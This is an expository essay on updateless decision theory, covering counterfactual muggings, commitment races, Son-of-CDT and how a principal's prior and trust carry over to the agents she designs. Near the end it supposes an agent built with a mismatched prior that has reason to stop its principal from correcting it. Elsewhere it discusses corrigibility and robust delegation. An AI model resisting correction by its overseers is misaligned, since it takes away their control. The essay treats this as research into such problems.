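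*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* derives an awkward answer to the question of how long an agent should go on judging from that time. Suppose an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a program that will face Omega later. It only has to decide whether the program pays, which amounts to taking or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI takes the bet. Reflective consistency, which means that an agent doesn't want to replace its own way of deciding, then seems to require a fixed "logical prior", so that the AI would go on paying even when the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

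The *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggest that the agent should pay in the mugging, using a logical prior inherited from less powerful creators, but should still calculate the digit if someone offers it a straight bet. That seems sensible, but someone has to specify the prior. In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski imagines a mugging that depends on whether some large number is prime. An agent that knows enough about primes will know the answer and refuse, while one that knows nothing about them may not understand the offer well enough to judge it. An agent could also know some of the many rules of thumb for spotting primes, and Demski sees no clear line between "too updateless" and "not updateless enough".

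One commenter thought the agent would have trouble even recognising a suitable bet. If it is too weak to prove what the digit is, it is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to find, and a little more computation might reveal the answer. Demski replied that the agent could guess that the digit is hard to find, from experience or from the assumptions that cryptographers rely on. The agent's results also depend on how Omega picks its questions. If Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers a prize for each one that turns out to be true, an agent that assigns every statement a probability of one half will pay every time and never win.

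### Letting an early stage of reasoning choose

Demski had already proposed a procedure for this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. The probabilities improve as the market runs. The agent first runs the market for a short time and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the later state of the market and returns an act. The agent then runs the market for much longer and takes the act that the policy returns. It therefore uses what it learns later only in the way it chose at the start.

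In the mugging on a digit of pi, this agent pays as long as the early stage can't compute the digit. It also does well in Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. If the predictor can follow the early stage's reasoning, the early stage does best by choosing a policy of taking one box. The agent then sticks to that policy, even though it can work out the prediction before it chooses, which would otherwise seem a reason to treat the contents of the box as settled and take both boxes.

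In another of Demski's cases, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only because the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. The agent plants them if its early stage doesn't yet know that the agent exists. If the early stage has sense data or axioms about itself, it may already know this, and then the agent has no reason to plant anything.

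The method may fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as a random experiment, so an agent that crosses on purpose is safe. Demski sketched a proof that the agent will still eventually refuse to cross, because the early stage, however slowly it grows, becomes powerful enough to find an argument against crossing. Christiano doubted the proof in the comments, and Demski agreed that it needed more checking.

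The bigger difficulty is deciding when the early stage should end. If it runs too long, its probabilities will reflect the facts that the agent wanted to ignore. If it stops too soon, its probabilities are close to worthless, and they determine how the agent will behave from then on. Demski called the method "a dirty trick" because it works only if someone chooses the stopping point well, and it doesn't specify how to do that. He thought that an AI that ignores too much might give up control to beings that we don't think exist, and that one that ignores too little might miss chances to cooperate.

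Ngo asked why an even earlier stage shouldn't choose how to use the early one. Soto answered that extra stages protect the agent from more unwanted facts, but the first stage then makes sillier decisions. In his view, nobody can solve this in general, because to know which facts to ignore, you must either have thought about them already or have been lucky with your prior. Soto thinks real agents do something closer to policy selection with a slow learner in charge. A small, slow part of the agent recommends policies to a larger, faster part. The faster part may keep paying Omega for a long time, but the slow part may eventually change its recommendation.

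Under a proposal called UDT 1.01, an agent judges an act's ordinary effects on the future using its present beliefs. For effects on branches that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which branch it was in. It chooses that self because a later one would consider the matter settled, and an earlier one would rather leave the decision to someone better informed. This seems a natural rule for a coin toss, but it is harder to apply to what the agent learns by thinking, because the agent may also revise its estimate of how its acts affect other branches.

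### Why an agent can't simply learn everything and then choose

Soto set out the general difficulty in 2024. If you learn the trillionth digit of pi, you may understand mathematics better and handle some situations you can't foresee. But if your choices depend on the digit, the self who finds that it is even and the self who would have found that it was odd no longer work together, and you lose what you could have gained by paying Omega. The same is true of every other fact. Soto concludes that no level of updatelessness captures both the benefit of using information and the strategic benefit of not using it.

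Soto objects to the obvious approach of learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned. If it didn't, the agent would just be updateless about those facts.

You could get both benefits if you knew exactly which situations you would face. If you needed the digit only to answer a quiz show question, you could plan to calculate it there and ignore it everywhere else. If you expected only one mugging, you could commit to paying in that case and learn the digit anyway. Usually you don't know what you'll face, so you have to guess which facts will be safe to use.

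Someone replying to Soto proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still pay when Omega tosses a coin. It loses money when Omega uses a digit of pi, but the commenter thought such cases would be rare and accepted the loss. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information, but he worried more that other agents might gain an advantage by ignoring calculations too. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), it still seemed worthwhile to Demski to ignore observations but not logical facts, though he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

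### When both drivers commit

The strategic benefit of ignoring information is clearest in the game of Chicken. In Macé and colleagues' version, Alice loses 1 if she swerves while the other driver dares, and 10 if they crash. If the other driver predicts her choice and responds sensibly, she does best to commit to daring. So she has a reason to decide before she learns what the other driver will do.

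If the other driver thinks the same way, both commit and they crash. To Alice, a driver who has already committed is just like one who dares no matter what, so the earlier threshold of 1/10 applies. If the remaining drivers all predict her and respond, she does best to commit as long as she thinks fewer than one driver in ten has already committed, and each driver can easily believe that about the other.

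Demski describes this as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". An updateless agent wants to settle on its policy before others settle on theirs, so that they have to react to it. This succeeds against updateful agents, but two updateless agents have to choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Trying to be fair by judging from behind a veil of ignorance doesn't help much, because each agent is ignorant of the other and can't be sure that it has chosen the same veil.

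In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI risk, named this the commitment races problem. Even commitments that aren't greedy can conflict. He imagines two AIs that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. Their formulas for a fair bargain differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each regards the other's fair demand as bullying and they end up at war. Kokotajlo worries that the race rewards an AI for committing before it is clever enough to foresee this, and that merely thinking about what the other side might do can count as learning too much.

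Yudkowsky argues that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. To him, learning just means reacting to new facts as your past self would have wanted you to in that branch. An updateless agent can look at the other driver and still keep its policy, so "you should never need to remain ignorant of anything". The exception would be if another agent punished you just for having learned something, even though doing so harmed the punisher.

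Soto agreed, and said that "scared of information" had been a caricature. He meant that an agent chooses whether to let a later act depend on a later fact. An updateless agent must make that choice using its prior, and agents with different priors will make it differently. So Yudkowsky corrected the description of the problem, but two agents that know everything about each other can still follow policies that make them crash.

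Yudkowsky also thinks sensible agents would avoid the crash, and shows how with an example about dividing $10. Suppose you think an even split is fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave you both with nothing. Yudkowsky says you should agree with a probability just under 5/6. The other player can then expect slightly less than $5, so they gain nothing by making the threat, and you still reach a deal most of the time. This also works against someone who committed to the demand first.

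Dai had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 but couldn't see how to turn this example into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing properties a solution should have and didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either. Kokotajlo suggested a form of selective ignorance, in which a young AI keeps learning about most things but puts off thinking about what hostile agents might do. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally gave similar advice, to avoid simulating the other side until you have committed. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the scheme might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

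### Possibilities that nobody had thought of

An agent that commits early may also have failed to think of something important, as Alice failed to think of drivers who never swerve. Macé and colleagues think that staying closed-minded, and so sticking to the original plan, is clearly a mistake in such cases. Sometimes it isn't possible, as in Soto's example of planning a move in a board game and then discovering that the rules don't allow it.

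But an opponent can exploit open-mindedness. Suppose Alice decides that she should have given drivers who never swerve a probability of 0.2. Her expected loss is 2 if she always dares and 1 if she swerves when the opponent dares, so she should swerve. An ordinary opponent who predicts this will dare, because daring makes her think of drivers who never swerve. She swerves and loses 1, although this opponent would have swerved if she had been sure to dare.

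Macé and colleagues therefore define two versions of open-minded updatelessness. An agent that follows the "ex ante optimal" version adopts whichever available policy looks best from the revised starting point, so Alice swerves. An agent that follows the "unexploitable" version does the same unless doing so would let somebody exploit its new awareness, in which case it keeps to a plan that was acceptable before. Under this version, Alice keeps daring. Compared with swerving, she does better by 1 against the 80% of drivers who are ordinary but worse by 9 against the 20% who are crazy, so on average she is worse off by 1.

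No policy gives Alice both properties here. If she swerves at a daring driver, an ordinary opponent can exploit her, and if she dares, she is following a plan that she now considers worse. Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version. The payoffs support that preference, because an agent that refuses ever to be exploited can lose a lot when the threat is real.

Alice also needs a way to arrive at the 0.2. If she treated the two kinds of driver as equally likely because she had no reason to favour either, she would get 0.5. She might instead think about how evolution shapes the way her opponents reason. Under a popular principle called reverse Bayesianism, if she used to think one old hypothesis twice as likely as another, she should still think so after adding a new one. But the principle doesn't determine how likely the new hypothesis is, which is the number she needs. Critics add that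 discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old hypotheses.

An open-minded agent might still choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues say it would do so only if open-mindedness took too much computation, or if it expected open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if it expected others to treat it differently. For instance, others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. Soto takes this to mean that open-mindedness doesn't escape his trade-off, since the agent is still guessing which commitments will turn out well. A commenter replied that if the agent knows of a specific danger in staying open-minded, it can already take that danger into account under the theory. If it knows of none, assuming that there must be one seems arbitrary.

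Anthony DiGiovanni and Lukas Finnveden use examples to distinguish awareness growth from learning by thinking. Your awareness grows when it first occurs to you that you might be living in a computer simulation. If you had already thought of that and an argument then convinces you that it is likely, you have only changed a probability you already had. Learning a digit of pi is like the second case, because you already knew that it was either odd or even.

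Many cases are mixed. Someone learning Newtonian physics meets laws they had never imagined, but may also come to believe something they had imagined and thought unlikely, such as that an object moving in a vacuum never slows down. New awareness also doesn't always affect a decision. Suppose you forecast the chance of regime change in a country from past frequencies, and a natural disaster then brings the government down. You may never have thought of that cause, but if your records included governments that fell after disasters, your forecast had already accounted for it.

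### Lizard worlds and the need to learn

In 2024 Demski defended open-mindedness on the more basic ground that a fully updateless agent may never learn what kind of world it is in. He begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week. Omega tosses a coin only once. Each week it asks you for $100 and says that if the coin had landed the other way, it would have been giving you $10,000 a week for as long as you would have kept paying.

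If each extra dollar is worth the same to you however much you have, then under UDT you should pay forever, because the second week's offer is as good as the first. After a hundred weeks you have given away $10,000 for a branch that didn't happen. Demski expects many people to have doubts by then, and more if Omega uses a digit of pi. Some readers had no doubts. Over fifty years of weekly payments, you risk $260,000 for an even chance of $26 million, which is a very good bet beforehand. Demski later said that the example probably persuades only people who already agree with him.

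His second example is stronger. Suppose your prior gives a 50% chance of finding yourself on Earth, where Omega will mug you, and a 50% chance of finding yourself in Lizard World. The lizards like updateful behaviour and reward you if your policy is to refuse Omega. On Earth, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, you should refuse under UDT. Seeing no lizards makes no difference, because you chose the policy without using the fact that you are on Earth.

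An agent that can learn about many different worlds needs a prior that includes many strange ones, though nobody's prior gives lizards a 50% chance. One commenter answered that every agent has this problem. An updateful agent might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and the commenter thought the solution in both cases was a sensible prior. Demski replied that UDT has the problem with the god as well as the problem with the lizards. Another commenter suggested that worlds that reward a policy will tend to cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski admitted that he had overstated how often UDT would go wrong, but didn't expect everything to cancel.

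UDT allows learning in some cases. Suppose that one of two envelopes holds $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation will show which is which. An updateless agent will choose the policy of doing the calculation and opening the envelope with the $100. The obstacle to learning is hypotheses that Demski calls "nosy neighbours", under which value also depends on what happens in worlds where the hypothesis is false.

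He imagines an AI that thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be what's valuable, and that will find out which is. If rainbows are valuable, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If puppies are, filling it with them is worth 90, because they are harder to make. Each hypothesis has an ordinary version, in which only the AI's own universe counts, and a nosy version, in which what the AI would have made in the other universe counts just as much.

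| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

With ordinary hypotheses, the AI makes whatever it learns is valuable. With nosy hypotheses, it makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are valuable instead. A commenter found it hard to see why anybody would value rainbows in a world where they aren't valuable. Demski partly agreed. His point is that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which an agent can get rid of only by learning.

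He considers a condition that would ensure this, called Eventual Learning. Let Pₜ be the agent's original prior updated on everything it has seen by time t. At time t, the agent follows UDT using the prior P_f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind t but keeps growing without limit. The agent can therefore ignore a fact for a long time but not forever. It would eventually stop paying in the weekly mugging, but if Omega tossed a new coin each week and f grew slowly enough, the agent could go on paying, because it wouldn't yet have taken the latest toss into account. This is close to Demski's earlier policy selection and leaves the same question open, since the condition doesn't specify how fast f should grow.

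Demski also tried treating the branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times, each time offering $10,000 in the other branch. You maximise the product of what the two branches end up with, rather than the average, as in John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. If you pay twice, one branch has $300 and the other $20,500, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives slightly less, and paying five times gives zero because one branch has nothing left, so you should pay twice. Demski called this hand-waving, and it isn't obvious why the losing branch would agree to pay at all when the other has nothing to offer it.

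The standard objection to this kind of compromise is that the agent will want to rewrite itself as fully updateless. Demski answers that we should follow a prior as faithfully as full updatelessness requires only if we trust it, and we are still working out which prior we endorse. An AI whose designers were unsure of their own prior would need to learn which one they meant before applying UDT to it. Demski added that nobody had proved that UDT agents wouldn't rewrite themselves too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT.

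Such results depend on their assumptions. In the comments on Demski's 2024 defence, one researcher questioned whether a person's decision to program an AI to do something is correlated with the same things as the AI's decision to do it a thousand years later. The person probably decides much as other people do, and the AI much as other superintelligences do, so the person might not want the AI to act on its own correlations. Demski agreed that ruling this out was a big assumption, but he would expect UDT to need it.

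*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) also uses UDT to argue that consistency, taken to extremes, can hinder learning. Soto thinks Demski still hopes to avoid the trade-off. Demski says an agent that pays some of the time can get part of the benefit of ignoring the coin without sacrificing too much in the branch it is in. Soto accepts this for a series of offers, but says that for any single offer, the agent either lets what it has learned affect its choice or doesn't.

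## What an agent receives when its principal designs it

Demski and Soto disagree about how much an agent should leave out when it compares policies, but both start with an agent that already has a prior. An artificial agent gets its prior, and its rule for when to condition on new evidence, from its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The simplest case to analyse is a principal who can write the agent's complete policy, including what it will do when Omega asks for $100.

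### Building a payer or a refuser

In this version of the mugging, Omega asks the agent for money, but the principal keeps the winnings and bears the losses. She can build a payer, which hands over $100 on hearing "tails", or a refuser. Let h be the probability of heads from the standpoint she uses to judge her designs. Let a be how much likelier Omega is to predict payment if she builds a payer than if she builds a refuser. Building a payer then gains her

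h × a × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

compared with building a refuser. An updateful principal bases h on everything she knows, while an updateless principal bases it on an earlier state of information. For a, an EDT principal asks how strongly her design is evidence about the prediction, and a CDT principal asks how strongly it affects the prediction.

The table shows what kind of agent the principal builds in three situations, and how much she expects to gain from building one that pays. Omega predicts perfectly in all three. In the "future toss", Omega reads the agent's code and tosses the coin after the principal has built the agent. In "known tails", the coin has already landed tails, and the principal knows it. In the "hidden toss", Omega has already tossed the coin and predicted what the principal would build, but she knows neither the result nor the prediction.

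| | CDT principal | EDT principal | Updateless principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future toss | payer ($4,950) | payer ($4,950) | payer ($4,950) |
| Known tails | refuser (−$100) | refuser (−$100) | payer ($4,950) |
| Hidden toss | refuser (−$50) | payer ($4,950) | payer ($4,950) |

If the coin has not yet been tossed, the design causes the prediction, so a is 1 on every theory and no principal has a reason to build an agent that refuses to pay. If the coin is already known to have landed tails, h is zero for both updateful principals, and an agent that pays would only lose $100. The updateless principal still gives the heads branch a weight of one half.

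CDT and EDT disagree only about the hidden toss. Omega made its prediction before the principal started, so *a* is 0 for the CDT principal, who sees only the cost of paying, and 1 for the EDT principal. The updateless principal agrees with the EDT principal as long as she either reads "if" evidentially or functionally, or judges from a standpoint before Omega examined her.

An agent gets the same numbers when it considers binding itself, because writing another agent's policy is a way of binding it. The updateless principal passes her own precommitment point on to her agent, which pays in all three situations, as she would.

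Both updateful principals build agents that are more updateless than they are, even if they don't know the concept. If Omega came to either of them after a future toss and announced tails, she would refuse to pay, yet she builds an agent that pays. Someone who writes a complete policy has to choose the response to tails before tails is announced, so she can compare policies using only what she knows when she builds the agent. Later evidence determines which part of the policy applies, but doesn't change the policy. The agent therefore takes as settled whatever its principal knew when she built it and is updateless about everything after that.

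Small errors in Omega's predictions don't change much. If Omega is right with probability r about both payers and refusers, a is 2r − 1 for an EDT principal, so if she doesn't know how the coin landed, she still builds a payer when r is above 0.505. If she is 99% sure that it landed tails and Omega predicts perfectly, a payer gains her an expected $1. A CDT principal who can't tell whether Omega has already made its prediction builds a payer if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that Omega will read the finished code.

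The derivation rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the principal can specify every response and that the agent sticks to them. It assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her wherever it comes from, and that she chooses the design her own theory rates best, though many people would build an agent that reasons the way they do. It also assumes that nobody rewards or punishes agents for how they reach their decisions. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article on an explanatory website, gives an example in which this last assumption fails. A being called Upsilon fills the box only for agents that pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A principal who expected to meet Upsilon would build an agent that picks alphabetically, whatever her own decision theory.

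### Son-of-CDT

Decision theorists on LessWrong and related sites use the name "Son-of-CDT" for the agent that a CDT agent would write. They usually imagine an agent rewriting itself, but the same reasoning applies to a principal who builds a new agent.

In Arbital's example, a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m., and Omega will present it with Newcomb's problem at 9. The agent wants its later self to take one box if Omega scans it at 8, but both boxes if Omega scanned it at 6, because at 7 it thinks it can affect the results of the later scan but not the earlier one. Omega's information is equally good either way, since a scan at 6 lets it foresee the rewriting and everything that follows. According to Arbital, the rewritten agent, Son-of-CDT, uses logical decision theory (the family that includes FDT) for correlations that arise after 7 and CDT for those that arose earlier.

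This agrees with the derivation. The scan at 8 corresponds to Omega reading the finished agent's code, and the scan at 6 corresponds to Omega predicting what the principal would build. The known-tails case doesn't need a separate check, because h is zero there regardless of when Omega scanned.

Soares and Fallenstein reach the same result with a prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent first gets a chance to rewrite itself. Someone then copies it, each copy gets another chance to rewrite itself, and the copies play each other. At the first chance, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it won't rewrite itself to cooperate at the later one, because it now treats its copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same at both points, but it works out what its acts will cause from a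 later moment. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent at time t would rewrite itself to do, from then on, whatever causal reasoning at time t rates best.

They think this is dangerous, because anyone with a copy of an agent's original code can put it in a problem that began before the rewrite. In their Retro Blackmail case, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides. If it rewrote itself to refuse, the researcher would foresee this from the original code and not release the virus.

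The CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself. It reasons that the researcher is modelling a separate instance of it, whose choice it can't affect. If that instance stays as it is, the virus is coming anyway, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the agent is sure of this, it will pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. For the same reason, it wouldn't have rewritten itself before the researcher got the code.

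A human CDT principal has the same weakness if someone can predict what she will build before she builds it. People are hard to predict in that much detail, so the weakness may never harm a human designer. It could matter more if the designer is a program that others can copy, such as an AI writing its own successor.

In an Alignment Forum discussion about two agents who talk and then adopt a better decision theory, the commenter dxu wrote that a CDT agent can't really repair itself, because its starting prior is so poor that even rewriting its own code won't help. This diagnosis seems slightly off, because with a hidden toss, the CDT and EDT principals assign the same probabilities to the coin and still build different agents. The CDT principal loses the $10,000 because of how she interprets "if", so a better prior wouldn't help her.

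Agents built later also inherit the moment when the first agent was built. According to Arbital's short entry *Son of CDT*, the moment when the CDT agent wrote the code has "magical significance" for its successor, and any agents the successor writes will share that moment. Suppose a CDT principal builds agent A on Monday. On Tuesday, Omega reads A's code, predicts what A's successor will do and tosses a coin, which lands tails. On Wednesday, A learns the result and builds agent B, which Omega will ask for $100. A builds B to pay, because that was the best plan on Monday. A CDT principal who started work on Wednesday with the same information would build an agent that refuses. The first designer's knowledge can therefore determine what a whole line of agents treats as open, even if she doesn't help build the later ones.

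EDT has a similar instability, according to Soares and Fallenstein, but its successor is different. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that this successor, "son-of-EDT", tries to benefit the agents that its parent was correlated with when the parent made the change. It looks for more evidence about who those agents were and updates whom it tries to benefit. It doesn't cooperate on the basis of correlations that it acquires itself.

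For EDT, an agent that is "more updateless than its principal" ignores some observations that the principal would have used, but it also ignores correlations that she would have acted on in its place. Suppose two strangers build agents independently, and both agents later read the same book and start to reason alike. If the agents followed ordinary EDT, each would see its own cooperation as evidence that the other would cooperate. But the strangers' design choices were not evidence about each other, so an EDT principal has no reason of this kind to make her agent cooperate.

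### Facts in the prior and facts in the input

An agent that conditions on everything it learns ends up with the same beliefs whether its designer builds a fact into its prior or leaves the fact in a file for it to read. An updateless agent doesn't condition on its observations when it compares policies, so this choice matters a great deal, and a designer can easily build the wrong agent by accident.

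Suppose an updateful principal knows that the coin landed tails. She has heard that updateless agents do well against predictors, so she builds an agent that uses UDT with a blank prior. This prior spreads its probability over simple programs that might describe the universe and uses nothing that she knows. She then gives the agent her files, including a note about the coin. When Omega asks for $100, the agent calculates that a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and pays, although she wanted it to refuse.

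The agent understands what it has read about the coin. If someone offered it an ordinary bet on the result, it would bet on tails, because betting on tails after reading "tails" is the best policy from any standpoint. It also has the same goal as its principal, which is to make her as much money as possible. But it judges its policies from a state of information that she was not in when she built it, and she sees no reason to honour a plan based on that state.

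The blank prior is still better than some alternatives. An EDT principal would value three possible designs as follows.

| Agent she builds | Future toss | Known tails | Hidden toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful, like herself | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Updateless from the build | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |
| Updateless from a blank prior | $4,950 | −$100 | $4,950 |

The updateful agent refuses every time, because Omega tells it the result before asking for money. In these three situations, the mismatched prior costs the principal $100, while building an agent that reasons as she does costs her $9,900.

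Larger stakes change this comparison. An agent that gives the heads branch a probability of one half will pay $1 million of its principal's money for any prize above $1 million in that branch, even when the principal knows that the branch did not occur. A blank prior also gives some probability to many worlds that she has ruled out. Some might be like Demski's Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for refusing Omega. If such worlds had enough weight, the agent would refuse to pay in a future toss, and she would lose the $4,950 as well.

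The principal can solve this by conditioning the blank prior on K, everything she knows when she builds the agent. She gives the agent the result, P(· | K), as its prior and has it compare policies using that prior, without conditioning further. The agent then assigns heads probability zero if she already knew the coin had landed tails, and one half if the coin had not yet been tossed. It does what she wants in both cases.

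It is harder to do because nobody can list everything they know. If she leaves out a fact, the agent will treat it as something that could have gone either way, and it will do the same with anything she tells it to look up after the build. An updateless principal can make the opposite mistake and build the fact that the coin landed tails into the prior, perhaps because she is used to giving software all the facts. She then gets a refuser and loses $4,950 by her own standards.

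### Policies a designer understands and reasoners it doesn't

In practice, the principal may not want to write a complete policy in advance, because the agent may later have more time and computing power than she does. A commenter on *in defense of anthropically updating edt* considers an agent in a similar position, which expects its future self to be better at working out the best decision but worries that this future self will care only about the branch it is in, or specially about itself. The commenter thinks the agent should make itself updateless, remove that special concern and leave the details for later. Because this situation seems common, the commenter expects most agents in the universe either to descend from agents that made this change or to have been designed updateless from the start.

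This account is plausible for agents that can rewrite themselves at will, but it may not cover agents whose behaviour comes from reward. It still shows why a designer might want to give an agent a way of choosing a policy rather than the policy itself. Scott Garrabrant, a co-inventor of the logical inductor, has explained why doing so is much harder.

Garrabrant compares leaving out observations with leaving out the results of calculation. In the models where researchers can define updatelessness precisely, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing. It is as powerful at the start as it will ever be. One can therefore think of the agent at the first moment as the only agent. It chooses a function from observations to acts, and its later selves only look up which act to take.

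An agent that learns by calculating becomes more capable over time. Its early self can't write down the right response to every theorem the later self might prove, because it doesn't know what those theorems would imply. So it chooses a complicated program for the later self to run. Garrabrant concludes that an agent that ignores only observations hands control to a simple policy it understands, but one that ignores calculations must hand control to a more powerful agent it doesn't understand.

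In the coin-toss version of the mugging, the designer needs only one line, "if tails, pay $100", and she can work out what it costs and what it earns. In the version that uses a digit of pi, she could also write "if asked, pay". But if she wants the agent to use its superior mathematical ability wherever that is safe, she has to write something like "run this program and do what it recommends". She can't check the recommendations in advance, because they depend on mathematics she can't do herself.

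A human building an AI more capable than herself is in the same position. Garrabrant therefore classes logical updatelessness as a problem of robust delegation, which is about how a limited agent can direct a more powerful one. Robust delegation also includes corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and the problem of teaching an AI what people value. In each case, the limited agent starts out in control because it designs the powerful one, and the difficulty is keeping control. Garrabrant thinks an agent can be stable only if one centre of control governs it throughout. That centre has to be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later, cleverer agent has to keep working on its behalf.

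One response is that anyone who trusts a system's decisions should also trust its decision about what to become, and so doesn't need to study the successor separately. This is reasonable when the system can judge its options well, but the early agent in Garrabrant's case chooses while its mathematical beliefs are still poor.

The contrast between the two kinds of updatelessness also depends on an idealised designer. A policy for observations is easy to understand only if whoever writes it can calculate the best response to each one, as the agents in Garrabrant's models can. Twenty yes-or-no observations have more than a million possible histories, and a human principal couldn't evaluate a response to each. She would have to write a general rule and rely on the agent to apply it, even if the only uncertainty were about how coins land.

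### When a designer would leave its agent alone

Demski and colleagues try to say when this kind of reliance is justified. By their definition, one party trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. If an AI trusts its later self in this sense, its properties will last. When a human is the one trusting an AI, the test of a proposed design is whether people who built it would have "cause to wish it were otherwise". They consider an AI's trust in humans central to corrigibility, because an AI with that trust wouldn't interfere when people tried to change it or shut it down.

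Their first theorem is that an agent using UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy at the start, never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For example, a robot that plans to rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to solder and then behave exactly as the rewired robot would. The two plans are worth the same. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore has an equally good alternative that doesn't.

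Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because one calculation settles everything at the start and there is no later decision-maker to trust. They want results in which the trustor can't predict what the trustee will do. Their theorem about UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time, comes closer. The agent doesn't know which acts it will choose later, only that it will use UDT 1.0 to choose them. Under several assumptions, it still doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself.

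The assumptions are demanding. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice to be at least as high as it would if it already knew which choice was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their results mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems, which show that an agent will want to keep its properties, are far from giving much practical advice.

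Both theorems also use a single prior for the earlier and later decisions, so they apply to an agent that trusts itself, or to a principal whose agent has received her standpoint. The principal with the blank-prior agent doesn't meet this condition. As soon as she realises that it will pay Omega over a coin she knows landed tails, she wants to change it, even though they want the same thing. The agent may not trust her either. From its own standpoint, it expects a policy of paying to earn $4,950, so it has a reason to stop her from making it refuse.

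A variant of the mugging in the same paper helps show which facts an updateless agent should use. This time Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. The coin is biased, all biases are equally likely beforehand, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. Suppose that on tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. Under UDT, the agent then estimates the bias from the tosses and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After nine heads in a row, the estimated chance of heads is exactly 10/11. After ten, it is 11/12, so the agent refuses.

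Now suppose Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Paying after a run of heads then raises the chance of a reward in every tails branch, including those in which the practice tosses came out differently. An agent following UDT therefore pays however many heads it has seen. In general, such an agent uses a piece of evidence when Omega takes that evidence into account in its prediction, and otherwise ignores it.

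Demski and colleagues want the results of calculation to work the same way, so that an agent with a poor starting point could still use what it later worked out unless it had a good reason not to. They suggest conditions that might be enough to ensure this, but haven't proved that they are.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a principal should hand a decision to an agent whose beliefs or values may differ from hers. Delegating can be worthwhile if the agent knows more than she does. Suppose she thinks two states of the world are equally likely, and a bet pays $1 if she names the true state and costs her $1 if she doesn't. If she chooses for herself, the bet's expected value is zero. If the agent would give the true state a probability of 80% or 90%, it will always name the right one, so delegating is worth $1.

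Delegating every possible decision requires much more. When the principal and the agent share the same values, it is rational only if she has what the paper calls total trust in the agent, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too. When their values may differ, the agent's preferences must also match the ones she would have if she knew its beliefs and values.

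The blank-prior agent doesn't meet this standard, if the prior it acts on counts as its beliefs. It expects paying Omega to gain $4,950. Even after hearing this, the principal expects paying to lose $100, because she knows how the coin landed. So there is at least one decision she shouldn't hand over to the agent, even though their values are identical.

She might still give the agent most of her work. Herrmann and colleagues show that delegating can be rational for a limited range of problems, or on average, even when the agent is significantly misaligned. If the agent earned her an extra $1 on each task, for example, she would come out ahead as long as it met a known-tails mugging in fewer than one task in a hundred. But they point out that an agent may face different problems from the ones its principal would have faced. People who learned that this agent honours bets its principal knows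 she has lost would have a strong incentive to offer it more such bets.

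## What an agent receives when it is trained

Developers train a modern AI system by letting it act, scoring the results, and running an algorithm that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent therefore receives scores, not its trainer's prior or her view about when to condition on evidence. Whether the scores lead it to judge its acts from her standpoint depends on how she calculates them and how the algorithm uses them.

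### The overseer's theory and the agent's

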